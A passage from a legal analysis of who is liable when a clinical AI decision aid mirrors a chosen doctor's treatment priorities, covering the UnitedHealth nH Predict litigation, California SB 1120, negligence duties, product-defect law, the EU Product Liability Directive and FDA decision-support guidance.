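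They also allege that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against these denials. People have wrongly cited this as a 90% error rate. The complaint, as Potter reports it, puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%. Of 10,000 patients refused care, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. These appeals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials, because patients who appeal may well have stronger cases than those who don't.

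The value judgment is in how closely staff must follow the tool's estimate, not in the estimate itself, such as a finding that similar patients needed 20 days of care. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 20-day projection, that is less than five hours. A looser target would have given more weight to the risk of sending people home too early and less to the cost of unnecessary days, without any change to the software.

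In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that the Medicare Act displaces state law on subjects that federal Medicare standards already regulate. The insurance bad faith claim failed for this reason, because the court would have had to decide whether it was reasonable to deny the care and to use nH Predict to do it.

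The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians make care decisions, and did not mention AI. The court could compare that statement with what the company did without ruling on which denials were reasonable. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeals process. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued new denials to patients who won their appeals and paid the few claims that neared a final decision, and he had to accept those allegations at that stage.

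The case may therefore end without any court deciding whether the insurer's priorities were acceptable. The obstacle is specific to Medicare Advantage, so it would not protect the invented hospital from an ordinary negligence claim. The surviving claims suggest that a patient might also sue a private hospital that promised in writing that patients' own doctors would make every decision, then required those doctors to follow the aid. In the invented case, Dr B was free to override the aid, so the hospital would probably have kept such a promise.

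The plaintiffs have also won access to evidence about how the company designed and used the tool. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, UnitedHealth must disclose:

- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- who developed and approved it
- the savings the company expected on care after hospital
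- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend how much of this care patients receive
- its internal AI review board's oversight of the tool

The court refused access to the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines because it was not persuaded they were relevant to the contract claims. A family suing for negligence should still be able to obtain a value setting, because the setting itself would be in dispute. The family in the invented case would want the committee's minutes, its reasons for choosing Dr A, and any record of how managers treated doctors who overrode the aid.

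UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, the step that would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. The company had asked for permission to change its earlier answer in August, in *Defendants Motion to Amend* (2026).

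The court allowed the amendment on 1 September. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), it also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and asked both sides to propose further changes to the timetable. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting class certification and about 6 December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial, but both dates may change. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

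### California's rule for insurers

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025 and limits how health plans and insurers may use AI, algorithms or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

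The Act also forbids the tool from relying solely on data about groups of patients, requires insurers to apply it fairly, and lets regulators inspect it. An insurer could still use an aid with a value setting to organise the evidence or suggest an answer. A reviewer who approved its refusals one after another without reading the files would break the rule, but that might be hard for an outsider to prove. The Act does not specify whose values the reviewer should apply when the patient and the insurer weigh an extra week of care differently.

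SB 1120 would not have settled the Lokken case. Judge Tunheim did not rule on SB 1120, but by his reasoning the Medicare Act probably displaces a state rule about how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions. SB 1120 also does not apply to the invented hospital, because its decision aid advised a doctor on treatment and did not decide whether an insurer would pay.

### Does Dr A owe the patient anything?

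Dr A influenced the patient's care without examining her or knowing she existed. Doctors who give colleagues informal advice are in a similar position, and American courts often find that they owe the patient no duty. In Reynolds v Decatur Memorial Hospital (1996), a paediatrician phoned a neurosurgeon about a small boy who turned out to have a spinal injury. The neurosurgeon suggested a test but never saw the boy. An Illinois appeals court held that he owed the boy no duty, partly because liability would discourage doctors from consulting each other.

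Minnesota's Supreme Court reached a different result in Warren v Dinter (2019). A nurse practitioner thought her patient, Susan Warren, needed to be in hospital, and phoned the doctor responsible for admissions. By her account, he said admission was unnecessary. Warren died of sepsis within days. The court held that a doctor can owe a duty of care to someone who is not their patient if it is foreseeable that the person will rely on the doctor's advice and be harmed if it is careless. It distinguished the call from an informal chat between colleagues because the doctor was in effect deciding whether Warren would be admitted.

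Warren only slightly supports the family's claim. Dr A could foresee that the aid would affect patients, but nobody gave him this patient's symptoms and he had no control over her treatment. English courts extend duties of care cautiously, by analogy with earlier cases. In Kapfunde v Abbey National (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a doctor who assessed a job applicant's health questionnaire for an employer, without meeting her, owed her no duty of care. The case is only a rough guide, because the applicant lost a job rather than suffering an injury.

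Someone who writes a clinical guideline is a closer comparison, because they also express general preferences that other people apply to strangers. In Snyder v American Association of Blood Banks (1996), a man had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association, which set standards for blood banks, owed him a duty, largely because it had great influence over its members. The court also upheld a finding that the association was 30% at fault for not recommending a test that could have screened out risky donors. In N.N.V. v American Association of Blood Banks (1999), a California appeals court refused to impose a similar duty on the same association. Dr A has far less power over the invented hospital than the association had over blood banks, unless the hospital requires staff to follow his profile.

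Agency law adds little to the case for holding Dr A liable. An agent acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control, with the consent of both. The aid acts for the hospital, and Dr A cannot direct what it recommends. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, a computer program also cannot be an agent, so the aid would not be Dr A's agent even if he controlled it.

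How Dr A came to be copied could change his position:

Suppose Dr A agreed to be copied, answered a set of scenarios and had no further involvement. A court would probably find that he owed the 82-year-old no duty of care. Even if he did, an honest preference for long trials of treatment would not be careless merely because others disagree with it. The family would need evidence of carelessness, such as that he rushed his answers, or that he knew the scenarios concerned young trauma patients but still assured the committee that his answers represented his views on very old ones. If he took part as an employee, the hospital would normally be liable for that carelessness.

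**He adjusts the profile over time.** Suppose instead that Dr A reviews the aid's recommendations every month and changes its weights. He is then partly choosing the setting as well as being the person it copies, and his work resembles writing and maintaining a protocol. If he noticed that the aid kept recommending ventilation for patients he would have allowed to die in comfort, and did nothing, the argument that he had a duty would be much stronger. If the developer paid him regularly, the hospital might no longer be liable for what he does, and his own malpractice insurance might not cover the work.

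**Someone copied Dr A from records without asking him.** Dr A has only treated other patients, so it is very hard to see how he could owe this patient a duty. He may have a complaint of his own. In the UK, records that identify him and show his decisions are likely to be his personal data, so the hospital would need a lawful basis for using them this way. The lack of consent would not by itself make the patient's treatment negligent, but it would help her family show that nobody had asked Dr A whether the profile was accurate. If he learned of the copy and thought it dangerous, he would have a professional duty to raise concerns about patient safety, even if he owed no duty in negligence.

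### Who pays under the contract

A hospital and a developer can agree between themselves who will bear the cost of a claim, using an indemnity clause in which one promises to reimburse the other. Stanford HAI suggests that developers could pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse, with minimum insurance requirements to ensure that both can pay. In its view, hospitals can bargain for such terms because many developers are competing for their business.

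That division does not fit a value setting well. If the aid copied Dr A faithfully, the output contained no error, and a hospital that followed the manual did not misuse it. A better contract would deal with the setting separately. The developer might promise a tested level of agreement with Dr A on cases the aid had not seen, and the hospital might accept responsibility for choosing him. The hospital could then recover its losses from the developer if the aid recommended aggressive treatment that Dr A would have rejected, but would bear them itself if he would have agreed with the aid.

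Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay the family £2 million, and the developer has agreed to indemnify the hospital in full. The family still had to prove that the hospital breached a duty and caused the harm. The hospital pays the family and then claims the £2 million from the developer. If the developer has gone out of business, the hospital bears the loss.

English law allows one company to pass the cost of its liability to another by contract. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from using a contract term to exclude its liability for negligently causing death or injury. But in Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire) (1987), the Court of Appeal upheld a term that passed the cost of a fatal accident from the owner of an excavator to the company that had hired it, because the victim's widow could still recover her damages.

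In the US, a contract can sometimes affect the patient's claim itself. In Sampson v HeartWise Health Systems, the Alabama heart-screening case, the developer defeated a claim of ordinary negligence for two reasons. Its licence left final decisions to doctors, and state law did not count it as a "healthcare provider". Although the family had not signed the licence, its terms helped show what responsibility the developer had taken on. A similar term in the invented hospital's contract might leave only the hospital and Dr B open to a claim.

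Hospitals and AI companies are still arguing over such terms. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI describing a "standoff" over who will be responsible for AI agents and control them. The American Medical Association wants to hold accountable whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the harm. Some developers have accepted part of the risk. Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance for its system that detects diabetic eye disease and assumes liability for injuries the system causes. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has also bought malpractice cover. An insurer covering the invented hospital's aid would have to price the committee's choice of Dr A as well as the software. It could reasonably ask to see how the aid performs with Dr A's values and with those of a colleague who favours comfort care.

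## Can a value setting be a product defect?

The family in the invented case could also sue the company that supplied the aid, but they would have to show that the aid was defective. Courts developed the idea of a defect for products like ladders, cars and drugs. None of the rulings below concerned a value setting, so how they would apply to one is an inference.

### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a cracked rung on one ladder, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect is a foreseeable danger in every copy that the maker could have reduced with a reasonable alternative design. A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings.

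A value setting can contribute to harm in three situations. The hospital may keep a developer's default that favours aggressive treatment. The hospital may choose a setting itself, as the committee chose Dr A. Or the aid may fail to follow its setting, for example by recommending full treatment after the committee has set it to mirror a colleague who favours comfort care.

| | Manufacturing defect | Design defect | Warning defect |
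|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's default harms | No, the aid works as designed | Possible, but the family needs a safer alternative | Plausible if nobody told the hospital which way the default leans |
| Hospital's chosen setting harms | No, the aid works as designed | Weak, unless the menu included an indefensible option | Plausible if the developer knew how the setting affected such patients and did not say so |
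| Aid does not follow its setting | Yes, if this copy departs from the design | Plausible if every copy has the problem and a more faithful method existed | Plausible if the developer's own tests had revealed the problem |

An aid that does not follow its setting most resembles an ordinary defective product. Suppose an update replaced one hospital's comfort-care profile with the default. A court could compare what the aid did with what the developer designed it to do, without deciding how long dying patients should stay on ventilators.

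If the underlying model responds too weakly to its instructions, every copy may have the same problem. The family would then need to show a design defect. Some models followed their settings more closely than others in the July tests by Yamin and colleagues, so an expert could argue that a more faithful alternative was available.

The developer might reply that it never promised a perfect match. If it promised 85% agreement with the chosen person, about one recommendation in seven could differ from that person's choice and the aid would still meet its specification. The family would need evidence from many cases, because a single mismatch would prove little.

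### Would another setting have been safer?

According to Stanford HAI, most American states require someone suing a manufacturer to show that a reasonable, safer alternative design existed. For a power saw, that might be a blade guard that prevents injuries at little cost. The obvious alternative to a default value setting is a different default, and it is hard to show that one is safer than the other.

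The invented figures used earlier for the 82-year-old show why. Of 100 patients like her, full treatment leaves 70 dead, 20 alive with severe disability and 10 alive without it. Assume that comfort care leaves all 100 dead within days. Count each death as 1 unit of harm, each survival with severe disability as d, and the burden of intensive treatment as b for each patient who goes through it:

- Full treatment: 70 + 20d + 100b
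- Comfort care: 100

If the treatment is no burden (b = 0), comfort care does less harm only when d is above 1.5, meaning that severe disability is more than one and a half times as bad as death. If b is 0.2, comfort care does less harm whenever d is above 0.5. Experts can estimate how many patients will die or survive with a disability, but d and b are value judgments, so a jury that found one default safer than the other would in effect be choosing its own value setting.

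Since Barker v Lull Engineering (1978), a claimant in California can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second option would make the developer defend its choice of d and b, but the jury would still have to judge that choice.

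The family would do better to propose a design that doesn't favour either side. The aid could display its survival estimate separately from its recommendation, list comfort care whenever that is a reasonable option, or stay switched off until the hospital has chosen a setting. These changes would probably cost little and would leave the choice of values to somebody else. A family could also challenge a default that no competent doctor would defend, such as the 91% referral threshold applied to a suspected brain bleed.

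When the hospital has chosen the setting, the developer has a further defence. In Scarangella v Thomas Built Buses (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver in the bus company's yard. The manufacturer had offered an optional reversing alarm, but the bus company had declined it because neighbours complained about noise. New York's highest court rejected the design claim. It held that a product without an optional safety feature is not defective if the buyer knows the product well and knows the feature is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks.

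A hospital committee weighing survival against comfort is like the bus company weighing safety against noise. But the defence would be weaker if the menu showed only names, because a committee that picked "Dr A" without seeing how his profile changed the recommendations could hardly have weighed the risks, whereas the bus company knew what an alarm did.

### Is software a product in American courts?

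The developer could also argue that its aid is not a product. In Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

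Rodgers v Christie (2020) is less favourable to the family. It concerned an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. A man released under this system allegedly killed June Rodgers's son, and she sued the foundation that developed the algorithm. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product, partly because it provided information and recommendations. A developer could describe a clinical aid in much the same way.

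In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in Garcia v Character Technologies, a case about a chatbot app and the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The ruling came early in the case, so it did not decide whether the app was defective.

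A problem with a value setting could lie in the idea it expresses or in how the aid works. A preference for long trials of treatment looks like an idea, so a court might refuse to treat it as a product defect. An aid that drops its setting without warning after an update, however, has a fault in how it works. The suggestion in Winter about software also fits an aid that fails to follow its setting much better than one that follows a setting the family dislikes.

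Mello and Guha's review for Stanford HAI shows that software claims have been hard to win even when the error was factual. Claimants in the 51 decisions struggled when they could not identify a specific design flaw, because courts wanted to know how and why the software went wrong. The claimants in Lowe v Cerner did identify one, a confusing interface that they alleged had led doctors to think they had placed an order when they had not, and the court upheld their claim.

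The review also found that algorithms perform better for some groups of patients than for others, which makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted the output for a particular patient. Courts did not appear to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about an ordering system could affect a later case about a language model. The review dates from early 2024 and many of its cases did not involve AI, so it gives only a rough idea of how a court would treat a current decision aid.

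The family in the invented case would find it easier than most of these claimants to trace the recommendation to its source. Rerunning the aid with another setting might show that choosing Dr A changed the recommendation, but the family would still have to show that this choice was a flaw.

### Who needs the warning?

A drug company normally has to warn the prescribing doctor, not the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and chooses the treatment. American courts call the doctor a learned intermediary. A company that adequately warns the doctor has met its duty even if the doctor never passes the warning on. This reasoning fits an aid that leaves the decision to Dr B, but not one that acts without a clinician. However, courts developed the rule for prescription drugs and devices, and might not extend it to software that only gives advice.

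An adequate warning would probably have to do more than tell doctors to use their own judgment. Dr B would need to know that the recommendation depends partly on someone's preferences, whose they are, and which way they shift it for a patient like the 82-year-old. If the aid followed some settings poorly in testing, Dr B would need to know that too.

The developer might put all this in a manual that reaches the committee but not Dr B. In Taylor v Intuitive Surgical (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, and that warning the surgeon was not enough. The ordinary rule already requires a warning to the doctor, so a developer in Washington would be safest if it warned both the committee and Dr B. It is less clear how much the developer could rely on the hospital to inform individual doctors.

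The family would also have to prove that a better warning would have made a difference. Dr B might testify that the recommendation played no part in the decision, or that Dr B would have treated the patient anyway. In Himes v Somatics (2024), a case about the risks of electroconvulsive therapy, California's Supreme Court gave patients another way to prove this. Even if the doctor would still have recommended the treatment, a patient in California can show that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused. This would help a patient who could discuss the aid's value setting with the doctor, but the 82-year-old could not have had that discussion.

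### When federal approval blocks a state claim

Federal law forbids states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to federal ones. Whether this blocks an injury claim depends largely on how the device reached the market.

Riegel v Medtronic (2008) concerned a catheter that ruptured in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during a heart procedure. The catheter had received premarket approval, the most demanding review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires scientific evidence that a device is reasonably safe and effective. The US Supreme Court held that federal law blocked the state-law claims challenging the device's safety. But in Medtronic v Lohr (1996), the court had allowed claims over a failed pacemaker that reached the market through 510(k) clearance. That route requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent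 to one already on sale.

Most AI devices have used 510(k) clearance, so most of their developers cannot rely on Riegel. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Riegel's protection extends to devices authorized through the De Novo route, which is for new devices of low or moderate risk. The protection does not apply to an aid that is not legally a device.

Even after premarket approval, a patient can sue over a breach of state duties that match the federal requirements. If the FDA had approved an aid with a particular default, a court would probably block a family's claim that the default should have favoured comfort care, because the family would be asking for a different design from the approved one. They would have a better chance if they could show that the hospital's copy did not follow its setting as the approved specification required. The approval would not normally protect the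 hospital from a negligence claim over its choice of Dr A's values.

### The European rules

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product, including cloud-based AI systems. A hospital that develops an aid for its own use can be a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a file containing Dr A's scores might not count as one on its own. But if the developer builds the file into the aid, it probably becomes a component, because the Directive defines components to include intangible items.

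Under European law, as in the UK, the test for a defect is the safety that the public at large may expect, not what one patient wanted. A product is also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. A European family would not have to propose an alternative design, as the American rule requires, but the existence of a better product would not be enough to prove a defect. The court would still face the disagreement about values when it asked what the public may expect, because the public has no single view on how long to treat very old patients in intensive care. People probably expect an aid set to favour comfort care to take that setting into account.

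Warnings matter less as a defence under the Directive. Its recitals state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A contract also cannot limit the developer's liability to the injured person, so a licence like the one in the Alabama heart-screening case would not remove liability for a defective aid.

The Directive also makes it easier to obtain evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents from existing records. The family could use this to request the aid's configuration and test results. It is less clear that they could make the developer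 rerun the aid with different values, since that would produce new evidence.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union rules require courts to presume some of these in certain circumstances. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
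- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

A missing log can fall under the second rule if the law required the aid to be able to keep one. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

A further presumption applies in complex cases. If, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving the defect, its link to the damage, or both, the claimant need only show that the point in question is likely. Machine learning is one of the factors that can make a case complex enough. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

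A presumption designed for missing or technical evidence could help a family show that an aid failed to follow its setting, because the evidence may be inside a model that nobody can interpret. It would help much less against an aid that faithfully copied Dr A's values, because experts could know exactly how the aid weighed survival against comfort and still disagree about whether that was acceptable.

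### Does changing the setting make the hospital a manufacturer?

Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that does this could be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent.

Courts must first apply any definition of a substantial modification in product safety law. If there is none, the Directive sets two conditions, and a change must meet both:

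- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Choosing Dr A from a menu the developer designed and assessed would probably not meet the first condition. The choice would probably also be within the manufacturer's control, which includes changes the manufacturer authorises or consents to. The developer would then remain the manufacturer, and would be liable if a defective option on its menu harmed someone. Carelessness by the hospital would not reduce what the developer owed the family, though the developer might recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

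The answer is less clear if the hospital creates the profile. Suppose the committee uses an open text box in the aid to enter an instruction never to recommend stopping ventilation. The developer may have foreseen that hospitals would customise the aid, but not in such an extreme way. It could argue that merely making a change technically possible is not consent. The recitals take that position on connecting outside components to a product but do not mention settings.

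The definition of control makes that argument harder to sustain, because it also covers a manufacturer's ability to supply software updates. Read literally, the definition would keep almost any cloud-based aid within its developer's control, whatever the hospital entered. A court might read it more narrowly, since otherwise a hospital could rewrite an aid's values completely without becoming its manufacturer.

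The rule could tempt developers to mention as few settings as possible in their risk assessments, so that they could later call a hospital's choice unforeseen. But an inadequate assessment might breach safety law, and the breach could lead a court to presume that the aid was defective.

### Which countries have adopted the rules?

The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service later than 8 December 2026, a date the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. But the new Directive treats a substantially modified product as new, so a major change to an older aid could bring it under the new rules.

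Member states have until 9 December to put the Directive into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known public progress. Germany has since adopted its law, which applies from the deadline date (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules by 9 December (CMS, *Transposition Time Updates*), so patients in Belfast may have rights that patients in London do not.

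These delays matter because a directive does not normally create obligations between private parties until a country puts it into national law. An Austrian patient suing a software company might have to rely on the older national rules, which the court would interpret as far as possible in line with the Directive.

National laws will also differ on some points that affect value settings. Reed Smith notes that countries decide for themselves whether and how to compensate pain and suffering, which may be the main loss for someone who survives treatment she would not have wanted. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the presumption in complex cases, although it is uncertain whether the Directive allows this.

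None of this helps much with a claim against a hospital that only selected a setting. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had influenced the AI's output. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

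The withdrawn proposal might have helped the family link the committee's choice to the aid's recommendation, but they would still have had to prove that choosing Dr A was a fault.

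## When do regulators treat the aid as advice and when as a device?

Regulators can examine a decision aid before a hospital buys it, while courts usually look at one after someone has been harmed. In the United States, whether regulators can do this depends on whether the law counts the aid as a medical device. If it does, the developer may have to give the FDA evidence that the aid works and is reasonably safe, but a developer can sell non-device decision support, which only advises a clinician, without showing the FDA anything.

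Congress drew the line between advice and device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets it. The guidance is not binding, and none of its examples is an aid that mirrors a chosen person's values, so what follows about value settings is inference.

### The four conditions

Software escapes device regulation under this provision only if it meets all four conditions:

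1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
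4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The condition on images and signals may determine whether many hospital aids count as devices. Software can meet the condition if it uses a radiologist's written report, but not if it uses the scan itself. Similarly, it can use a single blood glucose result, but not the readings from a continuous monitor. The FDA counts software as a device if it analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen measurements for signs that a patient is deteriorating. An intensive-care aid that based its survival estimates on readings from bedside monitors would probably be a device too, no matter whose values it followed.

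A developer could avoid this by giving the aid only typed notes and individual test results. The aid's status would then depend on the other three conditions, which are harder to apply to a value setting.

### Are Dr A's priorities medical information?

The FDA counts information about a patient as medical information if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to care. It means evidence-based knowledge and practices that the medical or scientific community widely accepts, such as those in textbooks, clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed research. Other medical information must be similarly reliable and omit nothing material.

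A patient's own preferences meet this test fairly easily, since doctors and patients discuss them all the time. Dr A's priorities fail it because they are not information about the patient, and his answers to a set of test scenarios are neither a guideline nor a clinical study. A developer could show that the profile predicts Dr A's choices, but no trial could show that his priorities are correct.

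The developer could reply that the profile is part of the software's logic, not an input. In its guidance, the FDA expects software to have some logic for ranking options, and mentions "a prioritized schema for recommendation generation" as something a clinician should be able to understand. Every ranked list of treatments reflects somebody's weighting of benefits against side effects, and the FDA accepts ranked lists. On this reading, the developer has to explain Dr A's profile but not prove it.

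That seems the better reading, but relying on it is risky. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not addressed tools that rely on novel data sources or proprietary algorithms instead of accepted sources. Weights published by a professional society would be easier to defend than one consultant's weights.

The closest thing to a value setting in the guidance is an order set, a prepared group of tests, drugs and instructions that a doctor can select all at once. The FDA treats evidence-based order sets tailored to "clinician preference" as non-device software if they meet all four conditions. Its examples include standard orders for admitting patients to critical care.

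An order set that Dr A wrote and the hospital offered to Dr B alongside others would fit this example well. The aid in the invented case goes further by reading the patient's record and recommending full treatment because Dr A would have chosen it. A doctor using an order set has already decided what kind of care to give.

### One recommendation where several are reasonable

Software can meet the condition on recommendations by giving a list of options, even a ranked one. It fails the condition if it gives a specific treatment output or directive. In January, however, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions.

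This is a decision not to enforce the law, so a developer that relies on it is still selling a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that such software still fails the condition and that the FDA could reverse this decision.

The policy covers only cases where one option is clinically appropriate, and in those cases changing whose values the aid mirrors should not change its recommendation. The setting matters when several options are appropriate. Full treatment and comfort care were probably both reasonable for the 82-year-old, so the policy would not cover an aid that displayed only "full treatment recommended". An aid that listed both, with full treatment first, could meet the condition without any leniency, though a tired doctor might respond to the two screens in much the same way.

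The FDA's examples are looser than its wording. In one, software recommends a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, based on the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and "patient preferences". If the patient's preferences can change the plan, more than one plan must have been medically reasonable before they were considered. The example still makes sense because a patient can refuse a drug, which may leave only one appropriate plan. Dr A has no authority to rule out options for another doctor's patient, so the example offers little support for an aid that copies him.

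Another example, more helpful to a developer, is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a surgical specialist. Two patients with the same back pain could reasonably disagree about whether surgery is worth considering, yet the FDA treats the case as having one appropriate answer. Covington observes that the guidance does not define "clinically appropriate". A developer could argue that the term covers the best choice among several reasonable ones. The FDA could answer that the back-pain software relies on the patient's history, symptoms and clinical findings, not on a third person's outlook.

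### Can Dr B review the basis?

The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by disclosing what the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts and gaps in the patient's data. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA asks for less detail in the January revision than in the 2022 version, because it now lets developers put the information most relevant to the decision first.

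In two of its examples, the FDA counts software as a device because the software omits information about the basis for its recommendations. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram but does not show the doctor which variables most influenced its suggestions. The other ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies but does not supply the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. An aid that followed Dr A's priorities without disclosing them would have much the same problem as the mammogram software, because the doctor could not see something that shaped the recommendation.

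As well as Dr A's name, Dr B would need to know how heavily the profile weighs survival against the burden of treatment, and whether that weighting changed the recommendation for this patient. An aid using Adams and colleagues' arithmetic method could show the target scores and each option's distance from them. It could also display a line such as "With the comfort-care profile, this aid would recommend palliative care."

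A language model's written explanation is a weaker basis for review. When Yamin and colleagues asked models to state their priorities, the answers did not predict the models' decisions well. A fluent paragraph about respecting Dr A's views might persuade Dr B without showing what produced the recommendation.

Even with full disclosure, people could disagree about what it means to review a value judgment. A doctor who doubts a guideline can read the trials behind it, but Dr B cannot check Dr A's priorities against evidence and can only decide whether to agree with them. The statute requires the clinician to be able to review the basis of a recommendation. A preference can be a basis, so a clear account of Dr A's priorities should probably satisfy the statute.

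The best objection is that the FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion, and a respected colleague's name on the screen might make this worse. Dr B might defer to Dr A as well as to the machine. If Dr B accepted the recommendation only because it was Dr A's, Dr B would be relying primarily on it, however much the aid disclosed.

### Urgent decisions and advice to families

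The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its recommendation. For example, an algorithm that uses a radiologist's reported findings, not the images, to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre is a device. By the same reasoning, an emergency triage aid, including a civilian version of DARPA's battlefield aids, would be a device even if it fully disclosed its value setting.

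Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", but the examples suggest its range. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device that the FDA intends to regulate. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, where doctors use it to plan and to discuss the decision with the patient. Use of the invented aid looks time-critical when Dr B consults it at night about a new arrival, but less so when a team consults it at a weekly meeting about patients who have been on ventilators for a fortnight.

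The exclusion covers only advice to professionals. If the hospital gave the patient's daughter an app that recommended full treatment, the app would be a device even if it displayed exactly what Dr B saw. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk software for patients, but software that makes recommendations about life support is unlikely to qualify.

The table applies these rules to several possible aids. It assumes that none of them analyses images or monitor signals.

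| What the aid does | Probable status in the US |
|---|---|
| Offers Dr B an evidence-based order set that Dr A prefers | Non-device, if Dr B can review its basis |
| Ranks several options by Dr A's priorities for a planned review | Non-device, if it discloses the priorities and their effect |
| Gives one recommendation where several options are reasonable | Device, and outside the wording of the FDA's enforcement policy |
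| Ranks emergency patients for treatment | Device |
| Advises the patient or family | Device |

### Changing the setting after clearance

If the aid is a device, changing whose values it mirrors may require a new FDA clearance. A hospital that switches to another profile on a menu the FDA has already reviewed is using the device as cleared. But a developer that adds a new person's profile to the menu is modifying the device, and normally needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A profile that changes who receives life support could well do so.

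Since 2022, federal law has allowed a developer to agree on such modifications with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, a plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The developer can then make the modifications without a new submission as long as it follows the plan.

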